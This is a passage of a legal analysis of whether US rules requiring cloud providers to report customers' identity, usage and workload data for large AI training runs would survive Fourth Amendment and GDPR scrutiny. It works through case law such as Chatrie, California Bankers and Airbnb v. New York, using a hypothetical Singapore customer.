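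The holding covers only cell-phone location, but the UNC School of Government thinks it casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information in general. In *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, the law firm WilmerHale is more cautious, treating *Miller* and *Smith* as good law that applies to a shrinking range of records. It predicts that a court is more likely to protect data the more users treat it as their own, or the more it reveals about their personal activities. WilmerHale's reading is better because Kagan distinguished the two older cases and did not overrule them.

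Lower courts have had only five months to apply *Chatrie*, and state courts had already split over whether police need a warrant to ask Google who searched for a particular address or name. The law firm Paul, Weiss cites *People v. Seymour*, a 2023 decision of Colorado's supreme court, as requiring a warrant, and *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a 2025 decision of Pennsylvania's, as requiring none. According to Fallon, a lawyer who compared *Kurtz* with *Chatrie*, the Pennsylvania court found that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected search records. These records resemble cloud usage data because people must send their search terms to Google to get an answer, much as a cloud customer must send jobs to a provider's machines. If other courts follow Colorado, cloud customers will have a better argument for protecting their usage data.

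The Amendment also restricts only the government. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) stresses that providers are not "state actors" and cannot be liable under it. If a provider learns something about the hypothetical Singapore company and reports it unprompted, that is generally not a government search. If a regulation requires the report, or officials pressure the provider into making it, a court can treat the provider as the government's agent. The Amendment is therefore a greater obstacle to compulsory reports than to the voluntary ones that the Cloud Security Act's sponsors describe.

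### Workload content

The Singapore company's code, training data and model weights have the best claim to protection. They are documents that the company keeps on someone else's computers but regards as its own, which is how Kagan described email and photographs. Gorsuch would probably reach the same result through property law, because cloud contracts usually leave ownership of content with the customer, who can copy or delete it at any time.

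Even Alito's reasoning could allow some protection for cloud records. He thought neither Miller's bank nor Google was a "neutral custodian", because both used the information for their own business. An IaaS provider that stores a customer's files without looking at them is much closer to a neutral custodian.

The government can answer that Kagan's remark about email and documents was not needed to decide a case about location, so lower courts do not have to follow it. It can also point out that providers' terms let staff look at content for maintenance or when the law requires, but this argument is weak. In *Warshak*, the 2010 decision on email, the court held that a provider's ability to read a customer's email did not by itself remove the customer's expectation of privacy, just as hotel guests keep theirs even though a maid may come in to clean.

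An agency might try to avoid the problem by asking for a fact about the content, such as by making providers scan customers' training data for biological sequences and answer yes or no. Alito made a similar argument about Chatrie, reasoning that the police had received a spreadsheet of facts that Google compiled, not the underlying files, and that nobody owns the facts about where they have been. Six justices still found a search, so the scan would probably be one too. The Supreme Court has held that a drug dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because a trained dog reveals only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. By contrast, the scan would reveal biological data, which is usually legal to possess.

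### Identity data

The case for Fourth Amendment protection is weakest for a customer's name, address and bank details. The customer knowingly gives them to the provider, whose staff use them to send bills and collect payment. *Miller* covers almost exactly this situation. A billing address also reveals little about how anyone lives.

Customers could try to distinguish *Miller* for details that a provider would never have requested on its own. A bank needs the information on checks to process them, but a cloud provider does not need to know where a customer's shareholders were born. If a federal rule made providers collect that information, a customer could argue that it had not been "voluntarily conveyed". The government would reply that federal law also made banks keep the records in *Miller*, and that nobody has to rent chips from a US provider. But the law in *Miller* mostly preserved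 records of ordinary banking. A rule requiring providers to collect new information for the government goes further, so the customer's argument is at least plausible.

A name can also matter more when it identifies the person behind other data. At the third step in *Chatrie*, the police received names and telephone numbers they could have obtained with a subpoena if they had already known whom to ask about. Jackson and Sotomayor still thought the officers should have had to show a judge probable cause before getting this information. A cloud customer could argue the same about a name attached to usage data, but probably only if the usage data is itself protected.

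The IP addresses in a provider's log are harder to classify because they give a rough location each time an employee connects. In *United States v. Hood* (2019), decided after *Carpenter*, a federal appeals court held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the IP addresses he used with a messaging app. The court reasoned that the addresses did not directly show where he was, and that he created the record only when he chose to use the app.

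If the Singapore company's administrator in Frankfurt connected four times a day, the log would have four entries a day, compared with 720 in Location History. But over 60 days, those entries could show which mornings the administrator worked at home. If the administrator connected by phone, a lawyer could argue that the log recorded a cell phone's location, which *Chatrie* protects even in small amounts. The argument would probably fail if the IP address identified only a city or an office. It would be stronger if the provider's app also collected GPS data.

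### Usage data

Courts could rule either way on usage data. The government's best argument is that the provider sells chip-hours and meters them as a party to the sale, and the customer wants its figure to be accurate. In *United States v. Forrester* (2008), a federal appeals court applied *Smith* to the internet and found no protection for the addresses of websites a man visited or the total volume of data sent to or from his account. Cloud providers also record traffic volume.

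*Carpenter* weakens the argument from business records, and detailed measurements can reveal far more than a bill. Researchers' software can sometimes tell from network traffic or power use what sort of model a customer is training. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by measuring the heat coming from it to work out whether someone was growing marijuana inside. An agency with second-by-second power readings from the Singapore company's chips would also be inferring what was happening in a place it had not entered. But the justices in *Kyllo* put great weight on the privacy of the home, so the ruling may not extend to a data center.

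*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) is a closer comparison. It concerned an Illinois city that recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes. A federal appeals court held that this was a search because the pattern could show when people were home and which appliances they were using. A traditional meter, which gives one total for the month, reveals much less. The court still upheld the program as reasonable because the city was running a utility, not looking for crimes.

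The same distinction would suit cloud records. Officials would learn roughly what the Singapore company spent from a total of 5.76 million chip-hours, but a detailed log of traffic among its 4,000 chips might also show them whether it was training one large model or running a chatbot. Courts will probably let the government have the total without a warrant. If they decide to protect the detailed log, *Chatrie* suggests that an agency could not get around the decision by asking for only two hours of it.

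Cloud customers have a weaker argument that they had no real choice about sharing their data. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern phones that most people carry all day. Many AI developers have to rent computing power, but people can take part in modern society without using 4,000 advanced chips. Customers can often view their usage records online, as Google's users could view their travels, but they cannot edit or delete the provider's billing records. That makes it harder to call the records the customer's own under either Kagan's or Gorsuch's approach.

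### Customers that are companies

Most customers who rent thousands of chips are companies. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that companies have Fourth Amendment rights, and the government generally needs a warrant to search the private parts of their offices for evidence of a crime. But in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about compulsory business reports, the Court wrote that corporations do not have the same right to privacy as individuals. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), it allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, although the company took great care to keep its processes secret.

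Whether a cloud customer is a company or a person may not matter much for content. A company's source code is a private document, and the government could not normally seize it from the company's office without a warrant or subpoena. The distinction matters more for usage data, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect records that reveal someone's family, politics, religion or sex life, and a company has none of these. Detailed records of its chip use might expose a trade secret, but neither case was about commercial secrecy. The subpoenas in *Miller* covered a business, Mitch Miller Associates, as well as Miller himself, and the justices drew no distinction between the two.

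Gorsuch's property approach could give companies more protection. One of the historical studies he cites found that "effects" included commercial goods, and property rights do not depend on having a private life. A large customer might negotiate a contract that gives it ownership of its usage logs and the right to have them deleted. But so far only one justice has endorsed this approach in place of *Katz*.

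A company also cannot assert other people's Fourth Amendment rights, because those rights are personal. That is why Alito thought it irrelevant that the circle police drew in *Chatrie* included a church. The Singapore company could not block a report by arguing that the log-in times exposed its administrator's habits. The administrator would have to object, and might never hear of the report. The provider has Fourth Amendment rights in its own business records, and those rights are especially important when the government demands records in bulk.

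### Customers abroad

Foreign customers may have even less protection under the Fourth Amendment. In January 1986, Mexican police arrested Rene Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican citizen suspected of leading a drug-smuggling organization, and took him to US marshals in California. US drug agents and Mexican police then searched his homes in Mexico with a Mexican official's permission but no American warrant. They found a tally sheet that appeared to record quantities of marijuana. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to the search.

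Chief Justice William Rehnquist relied on the Amendment's opening words, which protect the right of "the people". He read that phrase to mean those who belong to the national community or have "developed sufficient connection with this country". Verdugo-Urquidez had no significant voluntary connection, since he was in the United States only because the police had brought him there.

The Singapore company can point out that its connection to the United States is voluntary, since it signed a contract with a US provider and rented chips in Virginia for 60 days, for perhaps several million dollars. The search would also take place in the United States. Rehnquist reasoned that a violation is complete when officials intrude, so any violation of Verdugo-Urquidez's rights had happened in Mexico. If a provider copied records in Virginia and sent them to the Commerce Department, any violation would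 happen in Virginia.

Rehnquist's test is also weaker precedent than it appears, because Justice Anthony Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote for the opinion, wrote separately that he placed no weight on the words "the people". Kennedy thought a warrant requirement would be impractical for searches in Mexico, but that reason does not apply to a server in Virginia.

Later cases favor the government. In *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), a federal appeals court held that US intelligence agencies could collect a foreigner's emails inside the United States without a warrant because their target was abroad. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), a case about free speech, the Supreme Court treated it as settled that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Under those precedents, the Singapore company would probably lose,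 even over its model weights. Its claim is weakest for its records in Frankfurt, because both the company and the records are outside the United States.

A foreign customer has a stronger claim if it has a real presence in the United States. The Chinese doctoral student in Boston lives there voluntarily and probably counts as one of "the people". If the Singapore company set up a Delaware subsidiary with American offices and staff, and that subsidiary rented the chips, the subsidiary would have a much better claim than its parent. The 2020 decision treated separately incorporated organizations as having separate rights.

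American citizens keep their Fourth Amendment rights when they work for a foreign company, so an American administrator in Chicago could object to a report of their own log-ins. However, courts have so far given IP addresses little protection. An agency could reduce the risk of such an objection by leaving individual employees' log-ins out of the reports, which would still show the company's name and how many chips it rented.

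## Can the government demand bulk reports without a warrant?

A US cloud provider can challenge a reporting rule under the Fourth Amendment even when its customers cannot. The hypothetical Singapore company may have no constitutional rights, and *Miller* would probably defeat its claim to privacy in its name and bank details anyway. But the provider keeps those details in its own business records, which the Amendment also protects. The third-party doctrine does not apply to the provider's claim, because the provider has not given the records to anyone.

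A standing duty to report also differs from a police demand about a suspect because the duty covers a whole industry under a published rule, and officials need not suspect any of the customers in the reports. In such cases courts rarely insist on a warrant and instead ask whether the demand is reasonable.

### The test for agency demands

A federal appeals court had directed salt producers to obey a Federal Trade Commission order against unfair competition. In 1947 the Commission demanded new reports on how they were complying, though it had no evidence that anyone had resumed the old practices. Morton Salt and another producer refused to file them. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Commission. It compared agencies to grand juries, which can investigate just to assure themselves that nobody is breaking the law.

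Under *Morton Salt*, a demand is reasonable if the agency has authority to make it, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency can meet this standard even if it acts out of "nothing more than official curiosity". The U.S. Supreme Court took the standard from *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), in which it let labor officials subpoena a newspaper publisher's records without probable cause.

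The test still has limits. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), which *Morton Salt* cites, the Commission demanded a year of letters and telegrams between tobacco companies and their customers, and lost. *Morton Salt* also suggests that courts could step in if the government let fines pile up while avoiding a ruling on whether its demand was lawful.

The Commerce Department could easily show that the size of a training run is relevant to AI risks. It would have more trouble showing that its demand is definite enough if it left the reportable models undefined, as it did in its 2024 proposal. Defining them by a fixed number of computing operations would mostly solve that problem. *Morton Salt* is also weaker support for cloud reports than its broad language suggests. The two salt producers were already under a court decree and had to report on their own conduct, whereas a cloud provider that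 has done nothing wrong would have to report on its customers.

### Inspections and the chance to object

Housing inspectors and fire marshals also search places without suspecting anyone. Under the administrative-search exception, they don't need an ordinary criminal warrant if the search mainly serves a purpose other than fighting crime and a warrant requirement would be impractical. But a business must normally have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before being penalized.

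The leading case on that chance to object is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, dates of stay and method of payment, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The justices struck down the duty to show the records by five votes to four, because the police could arrest an operator on the spot before anyone had reviewed the demand.

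*Patel* requires only slight review. Officers can issue an administrative subpoena themselves, without probable cause, and a hotel that objects can ask a judge or an administrative law judge to cancel it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the opinion, expected few hotels to object. She cited a 2002 count of about 335 federal administrative subpoena powers. The ruling did not affect the duty to keep the registers, which nobody had challenged.

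A more lenient rule applies to closely regulated industries, where inspectors can sometimes search before the business has a chance to object. The inspections must be necessary to serve a substantial government interest, and the law must limit officers' discretion over whom they inspect and when. The Supreme Court has recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Los Angeles wanted to add hotels, but Sotomayor answered that hotels are not inherently dangerous, although criminals can misuse them. In *Opinion analysis*, a SCOTUSblog commentary, Little thought the decision narrowed the exception. Cloud providers probably fall outside it for the same reason as hotels, since most of their customers run things like websites and company databases. A data center that needs an export license for its chips may have a weaker objection, because it accepted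 government oversight to get them.

*Patel* concerned police who could choose any hotel to inspect at any time. A reporting rule leaves officials less discretion because it sets in advance what every provider must send and when. Sotomayor's opinion does not mention the 1974 decision that upheld bank reporting, so she probably did not mean to make every standing report depend on prior review. Such a requirement would cast doubt on ordinary rules like the one that makes employers report each worker's wages to the tax agency.

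### Bank reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require banks to keep customer records and report certain transactions. Under the Treasury's rules, banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. People who moved more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments across the border generally had to report that too. A bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the law.

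In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping and reporting rules 6–3. It held that keeping the records was not a search, because the government still needed legal process to see them. It upheld the cross-border reports because they concerned foreign commerce and large sums. The domestic reports did not violate the banks' rights, because the banks were parties to the transactions and already had much of the information. Banks had to ask customers for some details solely because the government wanted them, but the justices found those details limited and clearly described. That reasoning supports requiring cloud providers to verify and record who owns their customers.

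The justices never decided whether the domestic reports violated customers' Fourth Amendment rights. None of the depositors said they had made a cash transaction above $10,000, so they had not shown that the rule affected them and lacked standing to challenge it. The banks could not assert their customers' rights. Two years later, *Miller* made depositors' claims much harder to win, but it concerned subpoenas for one man's bank records, not bulk reports.

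The majority also considered only the reports that the Treasury actually required, not the much wider ones that the Act allowed. Justice Lewis Powell stressed this point in a concurrence that Justice Harry Blackmun joined. He thought a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and officials would see them without going through a court. Without their two votes there would have been no majority. If the Commerce Department started with reports on training runs of 10^26 operations and later lowered the threshold to a single server, a provider could fairly argue that *California Bankers* no longer covered the rule.

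### Congress's answer to *Miller*

Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants someone's bank records generally needs the customer's consent, a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request. For most subpoenas and requests, the agency must first notify the customer, who has 10 days after personal delivery of the notice, or 14 days after mailing, to ask a court to block access to the records. The Act protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people but not corporations, so it would not help the Singapore company even if a bank held its records.

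The Act also says that banks must still file any report that federal law requires, so they can file cash reports without notifying customers. The SCA has no such general exception. The comparison with bank reporting therefore answers the constitutional objection to cloud reports well but the statutory objection poorly.

### Reports on who owns a company

The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year. In *National Small Business United v. Department of the Treasury*, a summary of its brief against the Act, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute objected that law enforcement agencies could use the resulting database without a warrant.

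In March 2025, a federal judge in Michigan held that the Corporate Transparency Act violated the Fourth Amendment. That December, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that it did not, in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025). Hardy, Granwell and Danch (2025), of the law firm Holland & Knight, report in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act* that the appeals court also found the Act a proper use of Congress's power over commerce, reversing a district court in Alabama.

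The appeals court ruling has limited reach. *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled*, from the law firm Cranfill Sumner, explains that the challengers attacked the Act as a whole. A company could still argue that the Act is unlawful as applied to it. The reports contain owners' names, birth dates, addresses and identification numbers, but nothing about what the company buys or does, and each company reports on itself. The decision would therefore help the government defend a rule about who owns cloud customers more than a rule about those customers' training runs.

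By the time of the ruling, the Treasury had stopped requiring most of the reports. An interim rule exempted US companies and US owners and was still in force in January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CTA UPDATE*. The narrower requirement applies to about 12,000 foreign entities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025).

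### Coinbase's customers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can demand records about people it cannot name. In *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court let the agency use a "John Doe" summons to find out who had deposited 400 badly worn $100 bills at a bank within a few weeks. Congress then required the IRS to get a judge's approval for such summonses. The agency must show that the summons concerns an identifiable group, that there is a reasonable basis for believing the group may have broken tax law, and that the information is not readily available elsewhere.

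In November 2016, a judge approved an IRS summons for records of every US customer who used the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase from 2013 to 2015. The IRS suspected widespread tax evasion because only 800 to 900 people a year had reported gains or losses on bitcoin. After Coinbase refused to comply, the IRS limited its demand to customers who had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 worth of cryptocurrency in a year, which left 14,355 account holders and 8.9 million transactions. In November 2017, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Coinbase to hand over basic identity details and transaction records, but not its correspondence with customers or its background checks on them.

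One customer, James Harper, sued the IRS over his records. In 2024, a federal appeals court relied on the third-party doctrine to hold that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2025, a year before *Chatrie* gave such customers a somewhat better argument.

The Coinbase summons shows that the government can lawfully get records on thousands of people without suspecting each of them. But a judge approved the demand first, it covered three past years, and the IRS had evidence that many people in the group were not paying tax. Congress could give the Commerce Department a similar power. For example, the department could ask a judge for records of every customer who rented more than 1,000 advanced chips through a particular reseller. This would partly answer the complaint that officials cannot subpoena the records of customers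 they don't know about.

Under a 2021 law, cryptocurrency exchanges must report customers' sales to the IRS automatically, starting with sales made in 2025. Congress can therefore require regular reports of information that the government would otherwise need a judge's approval to demand, although courts have yet to test how far this power extends.

### Monthly reports on Airbnb hosts

New York City's 2018 ordinance on home-rental websites came closer to a raw-data design. Every month, Airbnb and HomeAway would have given the city each host's name, address, telephone number, email address and payment account details, along with the number of nights rented and the fees. The city wanted to find hosts who broke a state law against renting out most apartments for less than 30 days. The ordinance had no end date and did not stop the city from sharing the data with the police.

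In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the ordinance in a preliminary ruling. The city argued that the data concerned the hosts, not the websites, and that the websites' privacy policies had warned hosts about disclosure. Engelmayer answered that the policies might weaken the hosts' claims but not the websites'. The websites had good reasons to keep their records private, since competitors could use them and customers might leave. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2019) emphasized that the decision protected the companies' privacy, not the users'. Goldman's *Fourth Amendment Limits NYC’s Demands for Airbnb Customer Records* quotes a footnote adding that the websites had created some of the data themselves, such as records of the fees they received. A cloud provider could likewise argue that it creates its own bills and measurements of chip use.

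Engelmayer credited the city with keeping officials out of the companies' offices and listing precisely what the companies had to send. But he called the scale "breathtaking", because in 2016 the reports would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings. He compared the ordinance to sending every website the same subpoena every month forever, whether or not anyone suspected a particular host. The city defended the reports as more efficient, but it had sent the two companies only 15 subpoenas in all, too few to show that ordinary investigation could not work.

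Engelmayer also objected that the websites could not contest a month's demand before facing fines. The maximum fine for each listing was the greater of $1,500 or the past year's fees from that listing. He calculated that Airbnb could have owed more than $1 billion for 2016 under the city's first reading of the ordinance, which the city later dropped. The city said the lawsuit itself gave the companies a chance to contest the demands, but he answered that a ruling on the whole ordinance could not decide whether a later demand on a particular website was excessive.

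The companies had less success with their other claims. Engelmayer was not persuaded by their SCA argument, partly because they offered no facts showing that hosts would feel coerced into consenting. The companies also objected under the First Amendment to having to tell hosts that using the site meant consenting to the reports. Engelmayer did not decide that claim but was inclined to reject it, because the companies' privacy policies already said something similar.

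In May 2019, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts followed his Fourth Amendment reasoning in Airbnb's case against Boston. It found that Airbnb itself had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the number of nights guests occupied each home. That figure is similar to a cloud provider's record of how many hours a customer used its chips.

No appeals court reviewed the New York decision, because the city and Airbnb settled in 2020. *City of New York and Airbnb Reach Settlement Agreement*, from the New York City Mayor's Office, describes a revised law that requires quarterly reports. The law exempts listings with fewer than five booked nights in a quarter, and private or shared rooms for one or two guests. The reports still include names, addresses and payments. Engadget reported that hosts who refuse consent cannot list their homes. In 2022, the city passed another law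 that makes hosts register with it directly, so the city no longer depends only on the websites to learn who they are.

### Which precedent fits cloud reports

*California Bankers* is the closest precedent for reports limited to very large training runs. Like a bank, a cloud provider would report unusually large transactions that it took part in, whether or not it suspected the customer of wrongdoing. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, it might report a handful of companies a year. The 2024 proposal also covered only foreign customers, and the justices upheld the cross-border reports partly because they concerned foreign commerce.

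The comparison is weakest on the reports' contents. A cash report describes one transaction, while the 2024 cloud report would also have covered log-ins, security measures and past breaches. A provider would have to get some of this from the customer, and *California Bankers* allowed such questions only because they were few and closely tied to the transaction. If the department left out the log-ins and breaches, its report would be much more like the bank's. The department's position would also be stronger with a statute written for cloud reports, because the justices relied on Congress's findings about how criminals used banks.

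*Airbnb* becomes the better comparison as the threshold falls. A monthly file on each of a provider's 2,000 large customers would involve far fewer people than New York's ordinance, but it would share the basic fault of collecting everyone's records to find a few offenders. However, *Airbnb* is a trial judge's preliminary ruling, so other courts do not have to follow it. Engelmayer's emphasis on scale is also hard to reconcile with tax reporting, which covers many more people.

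Customers have a weak privacy claim because a cloud bill reveals little about their private lives. Providers have a stronger claim because a competitor could use the same bill to learn which customers to approach and what they pay. New York admitted that its public-records law might force it to release some of Airbnb's data. The Commerce Department could offer better protection, since the federal public-records law exempts confidential business information.

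The purpose of the reports matters more under the administrative-search cases than under *California Bankers*. Reports meant to show officials what new AI models can do look regulatory, while reports meant to catch foreign hackers look more like criminal investigation, which the administrative-search exception does not cover. In *California Bankers*, the Supreme Court upheld bank reports even though Congress wanted them partly for criminal cases. Banning the use of cloud reports in ordinary prosecutions would still make the reports easier to defend.

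The lack of a chance to object is the easiest problem for the department to fix. The 2024 proposal included no way for a provider to contest a particular report before the deadline. The department could let a provider take its objection to an administrative law judge and impose no fines until the judge ruled. Most providers would probably file their reports without objecting, as Sotomayor expected of hotels, so the delay would affect few reports.

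## Does European data law allow disclosure to foreign agencies?

A cloud provider's German subsidiary might break European law by obeying an American reporting rule, even if American courts upheld the rule. Under the GDPR, people keep their rights over personal data after giving it to a company, and there is no equivalent of the American third-party doctrine.

### When the GDPR applies

The GDPR applies when a company handles personal data as part of the activities of an office or subsidiary in the EU, even if its computers are elsewhere. The large US cloud providers have such subsidiaries and usually sign their European contracts through them. The GDPR also applies to a company with no presence in the EU if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behavior there. It protects people whatever their nationality, so a Chinese citizen working in Frankfurt has the same rights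 under it as a German.

Suppose the provider's German subsidiary runs the Frankfurt site where the hypothetical Singapore company rents some of its chips. The GDPR would clearly cover the administrator's log-ins there. If the company had rented only chips in Virginia, from the American parent, the provider could argue that the GDPR did not apply because it had offered its service to a company in Singapore and not to anyone in Germany. A regulator might answer that logging every connection counts as monitoring the administrator's behavior, though providers mostly keep such logs for security and billing.

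A provider has more freedom to disclose account and billing data than customers' content. It is the "controller" of account and billing data because it decides why and how to use them. For customers' content it is normally a "processor", which handles data on the customer's instructions. A processor may depart from those instructions only when EU law or a member state's law requires it, so an order under a US statute is not enough.

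Under *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, a processor that receives a foreign request must tell the customer without undue delay and should follow the customer's instructions. Only EU or member state law can forbid the processor from telling the customer. Under earlier EDPB guidance, the rules on foreign transfers apply to a processor in the EU even if its customer is outside the EU. The German subsidiary therefore could not treat the Singapore company's location as sufficient grounds for handing over the company's training data.

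### Which customer data is personal

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and a company is not a natural person. If the provider reported only that a certain company in Singapore had rented 4,000 chips for 60 days, the GDPR would generally not apply to the report. It would apply if the customer were a self-employed developer.

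A report that includes the administrator's name or work email address contains personal data, even though the administrator was acting in a work role. Log-in records usually count too. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a changing IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has a lawful way to find out who was using the address. A cloud provider can identify the person more easily because it knows which user account made the connection.

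The names and birth dates of a company's owners are also personal data, so a provider cannot treat owners' details as mere company data. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners. Allioui (2026), in *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, calls that ruling a serious setback for efforts against money laundering, and discusses a September 2026 judgment, *Jautiva*, on public access to information about shareholders. A confidential report to one agency intrudes less than publication, so these cases would not by themselves rule out reports on owners.

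Workload content may identify thousands of people who have never heard of the provider, such as patients in a hospital's training data. Model weights can also be personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because users can sometimes extract parts of the training data from them.

Replacing names with codes helps only in some cases. In *EDPS v. SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people it describes. But the US Commerce Department could often subpoena a missing name, or guess it if a company had only one administrator.

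In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would narrow the definition of personal data. Germany and Sweden wanted to exclude information when the organization holding it cannot identify the person, while Portugal wanted no change (Tar, 2026, *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed on a joint position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*), which *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes as weakening data protection. The European Parliament must also agree before the package becomes law. The German and Swedish version would make little difference to reports on customers, because a cloud provider can usually identify the people in its account records.

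### The two-step test

Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, a company must have both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, as for any use of personal data, and a ground under Chapter V for sending the data out of the EU before it gives the data to a foreign authority. The authority's request provides neither. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Board is made up of the regulators who decide which companies to fine.

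Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. The obvious one for a provider facing a reporting rule is compliance with a "legal obligation", but under Article 6(3) that obligation must be laid down in EU or member state law. IEEPA and ECRA don't qualify, and neither would a new US statute written for cloud reports. If they did, any foreign legislature could override the GDPR by ordering companies to hand over data.

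Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or agency decision requiring disclosure "may only be recognised or enforceable in any manner" if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A German court would not enforce a US Commerce Department fine against an American cloud provider's German subsidiary for refusing to report customer data. Article 48 does not prevent the department from fining the parent company in the United States.

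Article 48 also allows for disclosure without a treaty. It applies "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer", so the provider may send the data if it can pass both tests another way.

The EDPB reads "decision" in Article 48 broadly, to include any official request from a foreign authority. A provider might argue that a general reporting regulation is not a decision, because officials have not sent it an order about anyone in particular. This makes little practical difference, because both tests apply to every transfer of personal data out of the EU.

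Article 48 also does not apply if the department makes its demand to the American parent, which then asks its German subsidiary for the records. The subsidiary must still have a legal basis for disclosing the records and a ground for transferring them to the parent.

### Exceptions for occasional transfers

Chapter V allows transfers on three kinds of grounds. The first is a European Commission decision that the receiving country protects personal data adequately. Without one, the sender can use approved safeguards, such as standard contract clauses in which the recipient promises to protect the data. If neither is available, the sender can rely on the exceptions in Article 49.

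The Commission's current decision on the United States covers companies that have joined a privacy program, and an agency can't join. The Commerce Department is also unlikely to sign contract clauses that would submit it to a German regulator. Without a treaty, a provider that reports directly from Frankfurt would therefore have to rely on Article 49.

The EDPB interprets Article 49 restrictively and says it mainly concerns transfers that are "occasional and non-repetitive". Reports that every provider must file whenever a customer crosses a threshold are routine and repeated. One Article 49 exception, for a company's compelling legitimate interests, expressly excludes repeated transfers and covers only a limited number of people. A company relying on it must also inform its regulator and the people concerned.

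The exception for legal claims suits a single request better. Suppose US officials were investigating whether the provider had broken export rules by renting chips to the Singapore company. The provider might send the administrator's emails to defend itself. Under the Board's 2018 guidance, the exception can cover transfers for administrative investigations, but not transfers made only because a case might arise. It therefore would not cover a standing report on a customer nobody suspects, since that report relates to no case.

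### What could justify a standing feed

Consent is a poor basis for regular reports because people must be free to refuse it and can withdraw it at any time. The EDPB considers consent usually inappropriate when an authority is using its official powers. The Singapore company could consent as the customer under the SCA, but it cannot consent for its administrator under the GDPR. An employee whose job depends on using the cloud account has little real freedom to refuse. Consent might support a single disclosure that the person wants, for example to clear up a mistaken suspicion.

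The provider cannot justify the reports by writing them into its contract. Article 6 of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, but the EDPB rules out this basis for answering foreign authorities.

A provider might instead claim a legitimate interest in avoiding US penalties. It must then show that the disclosure is necessary and that its interest outweighs the person's rights. The EDPB allows this only in exceptional circumstances, and in one situation it has concluded that the person's rights outweighed a company's wish to avoid foreign sanctions. The provider's case would be strongest for a narrow request about a serious crime, with a foreign court available to hear objections, and weakest for automatic reports on everyone who administers a large account.

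The EDPB also says that a private company cannot rely on legitimate interests to collect and store personal data just to give it to law enforcement later, if this is unrelated to the company's own business. The Court of Justice took the same view in a 2023 case about Meta. If a US rule made the German subsidiary ask for shareholders' home addresses, the subsidiary would need its own reason to collect them. It could plausibly cite the need to check owners to avoid fraud and unpaid bills, but that would hardly justify collecting every shareholder's passport number. The GDPR can therefore restrict a provider-judgment design too, even if almost no files reach an agency.

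Public interest could be a legal basis for regular reports if European lawmakers chose to allow them. Under the EDPB guidelines, a provider may rely on this basis when EU or national law permits but does not require cooperation with the foreign authority. A US interest in national security is not enough. European law does recognize an interest in knowing about very large training runs, since the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the revoked US order. But the Act does not authorize cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department.

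The EU's charter of rights would also limit such a law. Belgium requires telecom companies to keep records of their customers' identities, communications and locations. In September 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, proposed that it find several of these rules unlawful (Court of Justice of the EU, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). He would allow companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data only if they kept different types of data strictly separate, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's private life. His opinion does not bind the judges, and telecom records reveal more about most people than cloud bills do. Still, it would be odd if the EU could send an American agency log-in records that it could not lawfully require its own companies to keep.

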